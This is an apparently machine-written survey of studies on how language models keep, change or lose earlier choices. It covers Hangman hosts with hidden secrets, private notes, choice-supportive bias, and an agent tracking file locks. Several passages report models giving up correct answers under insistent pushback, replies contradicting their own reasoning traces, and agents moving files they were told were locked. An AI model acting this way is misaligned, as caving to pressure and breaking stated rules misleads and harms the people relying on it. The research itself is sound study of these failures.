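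The proof's weak point is its third step, which assumes that the same host could have either secret. A host that uses "cat" in every game needs no private memory, since it can apply the same rule at every turn. Its replies are all correct for "cat", and other words also fit the conversation until the player's guesses rule them out. This host satisfies both definitions as written, so it is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. The proof shows only that no public-only host can be consistent for *every* secret that fits the conversation. The "cat" host can't do that either, since it would fail if its secret were "hat", but it only needs to be consistent for the one secret it uses.

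A fixed rule can give different words in different games. For example, a host could compute a number from the letters of the player's first message and use it to look up a word in a dictionary. The host could recover the same word at each turn because the first message stays in the context. The proof, like Shkolnikov's argument, excludes only secrets that differ between runs with the same conversation. A player with a copy of the host could discover a rule-based secret by running the copy. The definition of secrecy allows this because it requires only that other words still fit the conversation.

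A host can also satisfy the definition of consistency without choosing a word in advance, because it requires only that some fixed word match all the replies. At "_ a t", the host could flip a coin to decide whether C is a hit. At least one word fits either way, and if the host keeps at least one word possible after every reply, the finished game will match some word. To exclude this host, the definition would have to require that the word was fixed before the first guess, which a transcript alone can't show.

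Real models can hold a constant secret in their weights, the numbers they learn in training. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about one secret word each. The word appeared in neither the training conversations nor the prompts. For 95% of the copies, a second model that read the hints guessed the word at least once in ten attempts. These secrets stay the same from run to run, so the proof doesn't rule them out. But the copies would be bad at hosting Hangman, because they were trained never to confirm a correct guess.

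Deleting an agent's reasoning is more likely to destroy an arbitrary choice than a derived one. The clinic agent can often work out again that it should use SQLite, but if it picked one of several equally good port numbers, that number has to be written somewhere.

### Testing the secret in parallel branches

Reasoning models often make a secret choice in their reasoning trace, but chat interfaces usually discard the trace before the next turn to save tokens. Baldelli and colleagues observed this in a Hangman game with Gemini 3 in November 2025. According to the visible summary of its reasoning, Gemini chose "GALAXY" in the first turn. When the player asked for an A, the next summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini replied that there was no A. The reply was wrong for "GALAXY", but the player saw only six blanks and a miss, which were consistent with "JUNGLE".

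To detect such switches systematically, they copied each conversation after four turns and continued it in several branches. In one branch, they asked the host to reveal its secret. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. The five candidates included the revealed word, and all were meant to fit the conversation so far. The host passed if it said "yes" to the word it had revealed and "no" to the other four. No branch contained another's answers, so a host that made up its secret on the spot could not coordinate them.

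A host can still pass by luck. If it says "yes" to each candidate independently with probability *p*, it passes with probability *p*(1 − *p*)⁴, which is at most about 8%. A host with a strong favorite could do better, and one that always derived the same word would pass every time. The test can therefore expose a missing commitment, but it can't distinguish a stored secret from one the host works out again in each branch.

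Baldelli and colleagues ran 50 games for each combination of model, method and task. The second task was a diagnosis game in which the host secretly picks a medical condition and the player asks about symptoms. "Plain" hosts saw only the public conversation. Other hosts also saw either all their retained reasoning or a short note that the player couldn't see. The table gives the percentage of games passed. Both note columns use the version in which each update overwrites the whole note.

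| Game and model | Plain | All retained reasoning | Note, model decides when to update | Note, harness updates every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 50 | 76 |
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 72 | 98 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 12 | 92 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 78 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 66 | 46 | 70 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 120B | 26 | 54 | 50 | 96 |
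| Diagnosis, Qwen3 32B | 12 | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 235B | 14 | 82 | 26 | 56 |

On Hangman, the plain hosts did about as well as chance. Across the experiments, GPT-OSS 120B most often revealed "planet" and GPT-OSS 20B most often revealed "python", but the hosts evidently didn't default to these favorites consistently. One possible reason is that a host that hasn't chosen a word answers the letter guesses arbitrarily, so its favorite may no longer fit the board after four turns.

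Retaining the reasoning raised the Hangman scores to 82–98%. Small differences between the good methods mean little, because retained reasoning scored 82% on GPT-OSS 120B in the main experiment but 94–100% in a separate check that varied the branching point between the second and eighth turns. The plain host scored 8–18% in that check, so its failure doesn't depend on branching after the fourth turn.

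The diagnosis results are much weaker. Qwen3 32B never scored above 20% with any method, and it often named its condition before the player asked. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that safety training had made it too forthcoming, but they didn't test this. A host that gives away its secret fails even if it remembers the secret, so these scores are a poor measure of memory.

GPT-OSS 120B, by contrast, did fairly well in this game without any private text. It scored 26% with no memory system, well above the 8% ceiling for independent guessing, and 50% with Mem0, which stores facts from the public conversation. The host's strong preference for sarcoidosis as its secret condition may explain part of this, since a preferred condition that fits the symptoms can come up again in every branch.

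Hosts that kept their secret but failed the test did so in three ways. Some confirmed the revealed secret and at least one other candidate. Some denied the revealed secret and confirmed a different one. Others denied all five candidates, including the one they had revealed in another branch. GPT-OSS 20B mostly denied everything, much like the models that told Huang and colleagues "no" for every number. GPT-OSS 120B did the same in the diagnosis game but tended to confirm too many words in Hangman, so a missing secret can lead to opposite errors in different tasks.

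### A private note instead of the whole trace

The private notes are an example of private working memory, text that the harness includes in every context but hides from the user. In Baldelli and colleagues' study, the notes had sections for plans, facts and current observations. One Hangman note listed the word "planet", its length, the remaining lives, the letters guessed and the current board.

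In the fixed workflow, the host first reads the note and replies. A second call then receives the old note, the conversation, the reply and the reasoning behind it, and updates the note. Any secret in the reasoning can pass into the note before the harness discards the trace. In the other design, the host decides when to use an editing tool. With only this difference, Qwen3 32B scored 92% on Hangman in the workflow and 12% with the tool. GPT-OSS 20B scored 76% in the workflow when it rewrote the whole note, but 30% when it had to patch individual lines.

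Four existing memory systems, including Mem0, scored 0–14% on Hangman. In the published examples, their stored entries record that the player wants to play Hangman and has guessed the letter H. The systems save what the two sides have said, which doesn't include the secret word, so better search through those entries wouldn't help.

The notes usually stayed under 100 tokens. Retained reasoning took up roughly ten times as much of the context and kept growing, because every turn added another trace. This comparison counts only the private text that the host reads at each turn, not the extra call that updates the note, so the reduction in total computation is probably smaller than tenfold.

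## Hiding a model's own earlier answers

In the guessing games, the models usually had no earlier choice to lose, because they had never written one down. Once a model has answered a question, its answer is in the context, and an experimenter can delete it and ask again. If the model changes its answer more often when the earlier answer is deleted than when it is visible, then seeing that answer made the model more likely to keep it.

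### A second chance to answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind and University College London ran this test in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They used two-option questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The model answered, received advice and could then change its answer. The researchers made up the advice but presented it as coming from another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% (chance) and 100%. The advice agreed with the model's first answer, contradicted it or was blank. The model could see its first answer in half the conditions. In the other half, the researchers replaced it with "xx" and told the model so.

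Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in every combination of these conditions. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the rates were 85.0% with that answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible.

The blank advice gives the cleanest comparison, since the model learns nothing new from it. Gemma never changed a visible answer in this condition. When the answer was hidden, the published averages imply that Gemma changed it about 12% of the time, so showing the answer prevented those changes. The other 88% or so of the time, Gemma gave the same answer with no record of the first one, much as the clinic agent might choose SQLite again.

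Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, psychologists' term for people's tendency to favor an option because they have already chosen it. The bias also appeared in the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from its scores for "a" and "b" and adjusted to match its accuracy. When the advice was blank, the model's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy if the answer was hidden, but was 21 percentage points too high if the answer was visible.

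Three other models showed the same bias. The table gives their change-of-mind rates under contradictory advice. The last column gives the difference in rates between hidden and visible answers, averaged over all the advice.

| Model | Contradicted, answer hidden | Contradicted, answer visible | Average difference, all advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 19.4 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 16.7 points |
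| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 15.3 points |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | 24.5 points |

GPT-4o behaved differently from the other models. With blank advice, showing it its earlier answer cut its change-of-mind rate from 35.2% to 0.7%, but when the advice contradicted that answer, showing it made little difference. A developer who only asked GPT-4o to confirm its decisions would find it very consistent and miss how easily it gave them up when contradicted. The researchers also tried a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but it changed its answer more often when the advice agreed than when it disagreed, so they didn't analyze it further.

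### Whose answer the model sees

A model might keep a visible answer simply by copying it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right. In some runs, they replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was evidently processing the question again.

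Another possible explanation is that anything written in the context outweighs what the model learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the earlier answer were both in the context. The model still changed its answer less often when the earlier answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

The bias disappeared when the researchers told the model that the first answer came from a different language model of similar size. The model then changed the answer 31.3% of the time when it was hidden and 33.2% of the time when it was visible, which is not a significant difference. The researchers conclude that the model has a drive to be consistent with itself and is not merely anchored to whatever answer it sees.

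But the new prompt also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and the original prompt had no such warning about Gemma's own answer. Gemma may have ignored the answer because its source seemed doubtful, rather than because the answer wasn't its own. Attributing the answer to another model with the same accuracy as Gemma would separate these explanations.

Either way, the effect depends on a label, which developers control because they can write the "assistant" messages themselves. If the effect carries over to agents, moving a decision from an old assistant message into a note about what "a previous agent" chose could make the model less committed to it, even if the wording stays the same.

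Some developers want a model to be less committed to its earlier answers, for example when it checks its own work. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having the model review the work in a separate session, without being told that the same model produced it. The paper cites a debate experiment by Choi and colleagues in which removing the labels showing who wrote what cut one model's identity-driven bias from 0.608 to 0.024. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found a related problem in judge models, where information about an earlier score shifted the ratings of seven out of eight.

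### How far the advice should have moved the model

Changing an answer after contradictory advice can be the right thing to do. Kumaran and colleagues therefore compared the models with an ideal Bayesian updater, which weighs its initial confidence against the adviser's accuracy according to the rules of probability. If the initial confidence is *p* and the adviser is right with probability *r*, the ideal confidence in the first answer after contradictory advice is:

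*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*]

If the updater starts out 90% confident and a 70% accurate adviser disagrees, its confidence falls to 79%, so it keeps its answer. In general, it switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma 3 12B switched much more readily when it couldn't see its first answer.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal updater switches below this confidence | Gemma switched more than half the time below this confidence |
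|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The adviser in the first row is right half the time on two-option questions, so its advice provides no information. Gemma still tended to follow the advice unless its own confidence was above 77%.

With the first answer hidden, contradictory advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supportive advice moved it 1.10 times as far. The ratio for contradictory advice was 3.40 in Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 in GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that the models give too much weight to contradictory advice in particular.

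Some of this asymmetry may come from measuring changes in percentage points. Suppose a model starts at 90% confidence and mistakenly counts advice from an 80% accurate adviser twice. Agreement should raise its confidence to 97.3% but instead raises it to 99.3%, which is 1.3 times the correct change. Disagreement should lower it to 69% but instead lowers it to 36%, which is 2.6 times the correct change. The model would seem especially sensitive to contradiction even though it overweights both kinds of advice equally.

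Hiding an answer can therefore remove one error and expose another. After contradictory advice, Gemma 3 12B was 30 points underconfident in its first answer when that answer was hidden, but only 9 points overconfident when it was visible. In Gemma 3 27B, the boost from seeing the answer and the excessive reaction to the advice cancelled out almost exactly. GPT-4o was underconfident by 31 points with the answer hidden and by 25 with it visible.

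### Related tests from 2026

Kumaran and colleagues again report both effects across several models in the 2026 version of their paper, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. But the models in the 2025 experiments are now old, and the closest tests on newer models use different designs.

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of attributing the challenge, rather than the first answer, to the model. They had models write arguments for wrong options on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In a new session, each model answered the same question and, if it was right, was shown the argument for the wrong option. Some prompts presented the argument anonymously, and others identified it as the model's own from an earlier session.

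GPT-5.1 abandoned its correct answer 23.4% of the time after an anonymous argument against it and 30.4% of the time after one labeled as its own. The label increased the rate in all seven models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 1 point for Gemma 4 26B, 3 for Qwen3.5-35B and 19 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. This fits the idea that models give extra weight to their own words, although here those words opposed the current answer. The label also implied that the model had once argued for a different answer, which is itself a reason for doubt. No version named another model as the source, so naming any source might have had some effect.

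A different experiment removed a reason and left the answer in place. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. In some cases, candidate B had both, and all the models chose B at first. The user then withdrew B's priority, but B was still the correct choice because it had the highest score. The models were right only 46.7% of the time, compared with 93.1% when the withdrawal meant they should switch.

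Writing a short reasoning trace before the second answer raised the figure from 46.7% to 74.5%. Without a trace, the models often abandoned a decision when one of the reasons for it no longer held. A clinic agent that behaved this way might drop SQLite when told that the clinic had hired a database administrator, even though it was still true that only one program wrote to the database.

Park and colleagues also prevented the last token of the input from drawing directly on the model's first answer. Accuracy in the cases where B remained correct rose by 0.9 points, so the visible answer apparently had little influence. When they blocked the original evidence instead, accuracy fell by 12.3 points. But other parts of the text could still draw on the first answer, so information about it could have reached the last token through them.

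### Removing every reply from real conversations

The preceding experiments used short questions with one correct answer. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, used 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges, on subjects such as programming, business and creative writing, and removed the assistant's replies. At each point in a conversation, four models each wrote the next reply with the full history and with each of four shorter versions.

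GPT-5 judged the replies. It read the full conversation and two competing replies in random order, then chose the better one or declared a tie. It judged separately how well each reply answered the user and how well it stayed on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of these judgments and agreed with 74 on quality and 75 on topic. The table counts the models that did about as well with the shorter history as with the full one. This includes models that did slightly worse if the confidence intervals for the two win rates were at most 10 percentage points apart.

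| What the model received with the current message | About as good at staying on topic | About as good in quality |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Only the previous exchange | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Nothing else | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Summaries or the last exchange alone usually worked about as well as the full history and used roughly one-eighth of the context. An earlier version of the paper's abstract reported a reduction of up to tenfold. Removing the replies entirely worked less well.

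The replies in this experiment came from the chatbots that the users had originally talked to, although the title refers to the models' "own words". The researchers repeated the experiment with each model's own replies. Removing those replies improved the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B but lowered response quality for Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2.

GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the user messages after the first as self-contained requests, and the models did about as well on these without their earlier replies. Another 30.5% were follow-ups with specific feedback, such as a request to use Python instead of Java, and 33.1% were follow-ups without such feedback. On both kinds of follow-up, removing the replies clearly hurt the two models that had lost quality overall. The version without replies won about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2. In one conversation,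 a user who had asked for references wrote that "the second one is not working", which a model couldn't match to a reference without seeing the earlier reply.

Old replies can also cause errors in new ones. One user asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for t-SNE instead. With the old reply in its context, the model carried over a setting from the UMAP code and introduced a bug. Huang, Choshen and colleagues call this context pollution and found it in 14% of GPT-5.2's replies.

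To test whether the length of the history caused the problem, they replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length. None of the 96 affected replies they retested showed the problem again. Some might also have improved if GPT-5.2 had simply answered again with the original history, but the result makes length an unlikely cause. In one case GPT-5.2 apologized for the unrelated text as though it had written it, which again suggests that a model treats text in the assistant's turns as its own.

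### Why quality can hold while commitment is lost

GPT-5 judged whether a reply was accurate, complete, clear, helpful and on topic. Its instructions didn't include checking whether the reply kept to an earlier decision. If the clinic agent loses the message "I'll use SQLite", it might write excellent code for PostgreSQL. GPT-5 could detect the switch from the conversation history, but it could also reasonably rate the code as good.

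Accuracy can also stay the same when answers change. Suppose a model is right on 75% of two-option questions and changes 12% of its answers when they are hidden. If half of the changes fix mistakes and half introduce them, it is still right 75% of the time. When several choices are equally good, as with port numbers or the name of a character in a story, the model can switch every time without reducing quality.

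The comparisons also covered one reply at a time, and the next test continued from the same history regardless of what the model had just written, so a switch had no later consequences. By contrast, a coding agent that switches databases halfway through a project has to deal with the files it has already written.

User messages can also preserve a decision after the assistant's replies are hidden. If the user has written "yes, go ahead with SQLite", the choice is still in the context. To measure lost commitment, an experimenter would need conversations in which only the assistant states the decision, and would have to check whether the next reply follows it.

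### When the trace is right and the reply gives way

Anyone who keeps the reply and discards the trace assumes that the two agree. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, found that they often don't when a user pushes back. Their models answered a question and then faced eight challenges in random order, including "Are you sure?", an insult, an appeal to expertise and suggestions of wrong answers, none of which contained new evidence. When a model first changed a correct answer to a wrong one, a judge model read the trace, without seeing the question or the correct answer, and identified the option that the model had settled on in the trace.

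The main model was Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without a separate reasoning trace. When the model first switched to a wrong answer, its trace still reached the correct one 50.7% of the time on MT-Consistency, a set of 700 general-knowledge questions, and 50.0% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam. With separate reasoning turned off, the figures were 12.8% and 14.6%.

Reasoning made models give in less, though these percentages could be misread as showing the opposite. On MT-Consistency, Qwen3-32B abandoned 12.0% of its correct answers with reasoning and 30.1% without it. The approximate counts behind the reported percentages are below.

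| MT-Consistency | Reasoning right, reply wrong | Reasoning wrong or unclear, reply wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With a separate trace | 34 | 33 |
| Without one | 23 | 156 |

Reasoning mainly prevented cases in which both the model's reasoning and its reply failed. Cases of correct reasoning followed by a wrong reply rose only from 23 to 34, but they made up a much larger share of the remaining failures.

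The evidence from other models is more limited. GPT-OSS-20B, which also writes a separate trace, had a correct trace in 9 of its 17 first switches on MMLU-Pro. Gemma 4 31B reasoned within its reply, and its reasoning still reached the correct answer in about a fifth of its switches. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the rate for Qwen3-32B was 32%, based on 25 switches. Li and colleagues suggest that there is less opportunity for a reply to differ from its trace when the last step of the calculation is the answer.

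They checked their judge by giving 100 of the mismatched cases to GPT-4o, which found the same answer as the judge in 86 traces, no clear conclusion in 13 and a different answer in one. A few of the "correct" traces may therefore have reached no clear conclusion.

It isn't clear whether the models could see their earlier traces. Li and colleagues write that "history is carried forward" but don't specify whether this includes the reasoning. If they used a standard Qwen3 chat template, which drops old traces, Qwen saw only its earlier replies and had to work out the answer again each time. In one published example, after a single "Are you sure?", the model uses its trace to defend "the user's initial answer", which was actually its own, and concludes that C is correct, but then replies D. A model could more easily mistake its own answer for the user's without the earlier trace, but the example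 doesn't prove that the trace was missing.

If a harness drops the traces and a mistaken reply contradicted its own reasoning, the next call receives the reply without that reasoning. A choice-supportive bias could then help the mistake persist.

To find where the answer changed, Li and colleagues looked at the probabilities the model assigned to the possible letters immediately after the trace. In 84% of the mismatched cases they examined, the correct letter ranked highest, with an average probability of 82%. They conclude that something between the trace and the final letter overrides the correct answer. Chance may explain some of these cases, because sampling from these probabilities will sometimes produce a wrong letter, and the analysis selected cases where the reply was wrong. But the mismatches were concentrated in rounds where the user had suggested a specific wrong answer, which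 chance alone wouldn't explain.

Trying to repair replies by having the model rewrite them to match the trace lowered overall accuracy on MT-Consistency by 2.6 points. The rewrite corrected 13% of the replies it was applied to and harmed 56%. The researchers attribute this to the traces, which discussed both the user's wrong suggestion and the correct answer, so the rewritten reply could adopt either one.

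## Removing past reasoning from an agent that tracks file locks

Li, Krishnan and Padman did not specify whether their models could still read their old traces when users pushed back. Mouseli and Moayedi varied this in an agent that has to act on facts that keep changing. They controlled separately whether the agent wrote new reasoning and whether it kept old reasoning.

### Files whose locks keep changing

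The agent manages three log files and a file called report.txt. Each file is in the /logs or /archive directory and is either locked or unlocked. The agent issues one command per turn, for at most eight turns. It has to move every unlocked log file to /archive, never touch a locked file, and leave report.txt locked at the end.

The first message lists the state of every lock. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file. The agent learns which file the job toggled but not whether it is now locked, so it has to work this out or spend a turn checking. In one episode, two log files started out locked:

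| Moment | Event | gamma.log | beta.log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | First message | locked | locked |
| After command 2 | The job toggles gamma.log | unlocked | locked |
| After command 4 | The agent has archived gamma.log; the job toggles beta.log | unlocked | unlocked |
| After command 6 | The agent has archived beta.log; the job toggles beta.log again | unlocked | locked |

This agent was running without reasoning. It checked a lock after each toggle, which took three of its eight turns. It could have avoided these checks by counting toggles, since an odd number reverses a lock's state and an even number restores it.

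Mouseli and Moayedi measured how often an agent broke the rule about locked files. They counted only attempts to move or delete a file that was still in /logs:

*V* = attempts on locked files / all attempts

### Writing reasoning and keeping it

The harness always kept the earlier commands and every message about the files. Only the agent's own text varied between the three retention settings.

| Setting | What stays from each earlier turn |
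|---|---|
| Commands only | The command |
| Replies | The command and the rest of the reply, often with a short note such as "beta.log is unlocked" |
| Everything | The command, the reply and the full reasoning trace |

A "thinking" agent wrote a new trace before each command, and a "direct" agent wrote the command straight away. Two differences in the violation rate then give the effects of generating and retaining reasoning:

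*Generation effect = V(direct, commands only) − V(thinking, commands only)*

*Retention effect = V(thinking, commands only) − V(thinking, everything)*

Neither side of the first formula includes old reasoning, and both agents in the second formula write new reasoning. The table gives the violation rates.

| Model and episode length | Direct, commands only | Thinking, commands only | Thinking, replies | Thinking, everything |
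|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | 22.8% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | 15.2% | 4.8% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, 16 turns | 28.5% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

For Qwen3-8B in eight-turn episodes, generating reasoning lowered the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points. Retaining that reasoning lowered the rate by another 0.5 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. With 95% confidence, the retention effect was at most 7.6% of the generation effect.

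Generation also contributed more than retention for Qwen3.5-9B, at 10.4 points compared with about 1.4, but the estimate is much less certain. Retention's contribution could have been as much as 44% of generation's.

In the sixteen-turn episodes, which had seven toggles instead of three, keeping everything did cut the violation rate, from 4.6% to 1.7% (95% confidence interval for the reduction: 0.6 to 5.1 points). Keeping only the replies made no clear difference. The researchers didn't test whether the number of toggles, the length of the history or something else was responsible.

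The violation rate also covers only part of the task. Keeping all past reasoning raised Qwen3.5-9B's rate of complete success from 53% to 65%, seemingly mainly because the agent more often left report.txt locked at the end. Every prompt included the instruction to do this, so the agent still had it when its old reasoning was removed. Qwen3-8B succeeded 76% of the time with or without its old reasoning.

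The harness never removed the events, so an agent that lost its conclusion about beta.log could still work it out again from the first lock reading and every later toggle. Old reasoning may matter more when the harness also deletes or summarizes the events.

### What old notes do for an agent that doesn't reason

A direct agent writes no reasoning traces for a harness to keep, so Mouseli and Moayedi tested how such an agent would use old reasoning by taking 400 decisions per model from the histories of thinking agents and having the model make each decision again. The table shows violations per 100 decisions.

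| Model and mode | Commands only | Replies | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, direct | 5.25 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, direct | 9.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Old reasoning clearly helped the direct agents, but almost all of the benefit came from the short notes in the replies. Adding the full traces, often several thousand characters per turn, made no measurable difference.

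The direct agents also avoided violations partly by doing less. Qwen3.5-9B safely moved a log file in 24 of the 400 decisions with everything kept, and in 67 when it reasoned afresh with only the old commands.

The researchers then kept only certain kinds of sentence from the notes. For the direct Qwen3.5-9B agent, sentences that only gave the state of a lock reduced violations from 9.75 to 6.0 per 100. Sentences that combined a lock's state with an action, such as moving or checking a file, reduced them to 2.0. Repeating the word "Noted." to the length of the original notes gave 6.5, so the bare lock statements may have added nothing. The pattern was similar but not statistically clear in Qwen3-8B. If it holds for other tasks, a note like "use SQLite for the booking code" would help the clinic agent more than "database: SQLite".

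### Notes that go out of date

The agent's note about whether a file is locked becomes wrong the next time the lock is toggled. Mouseli and Moayedi selected moments at which the agent had correctly noted the state of a log file and nothing had happened to the file since. They compared the model's next command with and without an announcement that the job had just toggled that file. In 75 cases the note was "unlocked" and the toggle locked the file, and in another 75 the note was "locked" and the toggle unlocked it.

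The table shows how often Qwen3-8B moved the file, out of 75 cases per column. Moves in the first and last columns help the task, and moves in the middle two break the rule.

| Agent | Note "unlocked", still true | Note "unlocked", file now locked | Note "locked", still true | Note "locked", file now unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, notes removed | 10 | 10 | 19 | 16 |
| Direct, notes kept | 36 | 31 | 3 | 9 |
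| Thinking, notes removed | 36 | 19 | 2 | 14 |
| Thinking, notes kept | 52 | 21 | 0 | 19 |

While the notes were accurate, they helped the direct agent make more of the useful moves and far fewer of the forbidden ones. But once a toggle had locked a file noted as unlocked, keeping the notes raised the number of unsafe moves from 10 to 31. The agent acted almost as if the file were still unlocked, even though the announcement of the change was in its context.

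Old notes affected the direct Qwen3.5-9B agent differently, making it too cautious. When a toggle unlocked a file noted as locked, the agent never moved the file with its notes but moved it 10 times without them. The notes did not make it move the newly locked file more often. It did so 17 times with them and 20 times without.

Update sensitivity counts each right change as +1 and each wrong change as −1, then averages over both kinds of toggle. With its notes, the direct Qwen3-8B agent made 5 fewer moves after locking toggles and 6 more after unlocking ones, so its sensitivity over all 150 cases was (5 + 6)/150, or 0.07. The thinking agent with the same notes made 31 fewer and 19 more, for a sensitivity of (31 + 19)/150, or 0.33. For Qwen3.5-9B, current reasoning raised the sensitivity from 0.11 to 0.31.

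The average of 0.33 looks low partly because a score of 1 would require the agent to move the file every time it was unlocked, and agents often have something else to do first. The thinking agent moved the file in 52 of the 75 cases where its "unlocked" note was still true, so a locking toggle could have prevented at most 52 moves, and it prevented 31. For the direct agent with notes, a toggle could have prevented at most 36 moves, and it prevented 5. The measure also doesn't count checking the file as a response to an unlocking toggle, though Qwen3.5-9B often responded that way.

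Qwen3-8B still made 21 unsafe moves with current reasoning. One of the researchers read all 21 traces and found that the job had toggled the same file earlier in the episode. In 11 of them, the model wrote that the file had been toggled "again" but still concluded that it was unlocked. *Unable to Forget* (2025) describes a related problem in which models often return an earlier value when asked for the latest of many for one item.

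Mouseli and Moayedi then labeled each announcement with its place in the sequence, such as "Event after command 4", and added a sentence to the instructions explaining that each label marked a separate event. In a new run of both versions, the labels cut Qwen3-8B's unsafe moves from 26 to 13. They had no clear effect on the direct agent. The unlabeled version had produced 21 unsafe moves in the earlier run, which gives some idea of how much the results vary between runs.

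A harness could instead delete outdated notes. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested this with conclusions an agent had stored in its memory. After the researchers corrected the fact behind a conclusion, the model answered 90.7% of questions correctly if the old conclusion remained and 99.6% if they removed it. Accuracy was 99.1% when they replaced it with an unrelated statement of the same length, so the improvement didn't come from shortening the text. But this remedy requires the harness to identify which conclusions depend on the corrected fact.

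### Why a correct list of locks is not enough

The generation effect is the difference between an agent that writes a long trace and one that writes almost nothing, so the benefit might come from the extra computation rather than the trace's content. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and changed what came just before the command. The table gives the number of violations out of all attempts.

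| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 of 43 | 21 of 52 |
| As many dots as the model's own trace had tokens | 27 of 58 | 21 of 53 |
| A trace written for another episode | 23 of 28 | 10 of 25 |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 32 of 101 | 20 of 128 |
| The model's own trace | 3 of 52 | 2 of 46 |

The dots gave no benefit, so longer text before the command was not enough on its own. The correct table lowered the share of attempts that broke the rule, but both models made so many more attempts that the number of violations hardly fell for one and rose for the other, Qwen3-8B. With the table, Qwen3-8B checked a lock 18 times instead of 155 and issued 148 move commands instead of 79. It often tried to move files that the table listed as locked.

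The direct agents' mistakes in the main experiment support the same conclusion. Of Qwen3-8B's 112 violations involving log files, 106 were on files whose last stated value was "locked", with no toggle since. These agents also checked locks about twice as often as the thinking agents. Much of the 20.9-point generation effect therefore came from applying the rule to locks whose state was already in the text. Tracking toggles contributed less than the task's design might suggest.

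Without reasoning, the model has trouble with toggles when asked about a lock. Qwen3-8B's answers had an AUC of 0.99 when the last stated value was still current, but 0.28 when an odd number of toggles had made it outdated. A score below 0.5 means the answers favored the old value. When the model reasoned, the AUC for outdated values rose from 0.28 to 0.77.

### Swapping the reasoning between two histories

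Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether the agent followed its trace or its history when the two disagreed. They made pairs of histories that differed only in the starting lock of one log file, had the model write a trace for each, and then swapped the traces.

In 114 such pairs, Qwen3-8B with its own reasoning moved the file 45 times when it was unlocked and never when it was locked. Given the trace written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file 43 times. Switching the history while keeping the same trace changed the model's choice in at most two pairs. Swapping the trace had much the same effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

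They also built pairs in which the job toggled the file once before the decision. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file more often when it was currently locked (17 of 122 pairs) than when it was unlocked (4). With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked file in 37. With the traces exchanged, it moved the locked file in 39 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B rarely moved a toggled file with either trace, so the exchange made little difference.

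Liu and colleagues' trained agents increasingly ignored conflicting traces, but those traces came from randomly chosen situations. Mouseli and Moayedi's traces came from nearly identical histories and named the right files, so the model had less reason to disregard them. The agents in the two studies were also trained differently, which may matter as much.

A further test changed only the explicit statements about the lock inside a trace. In just one pair did this change whether the agent moved the file. One edited trace listed alpha.log as "unlocked" but kept the model's old conclusion, "don't touch", and the agent left the file alone. Similarly, in Garcia's arithmetic results, the stated answer often mattered more than the steps before it. A developer who corrects a fact in an agent's notes may therefore also need to correct the plan based on it.

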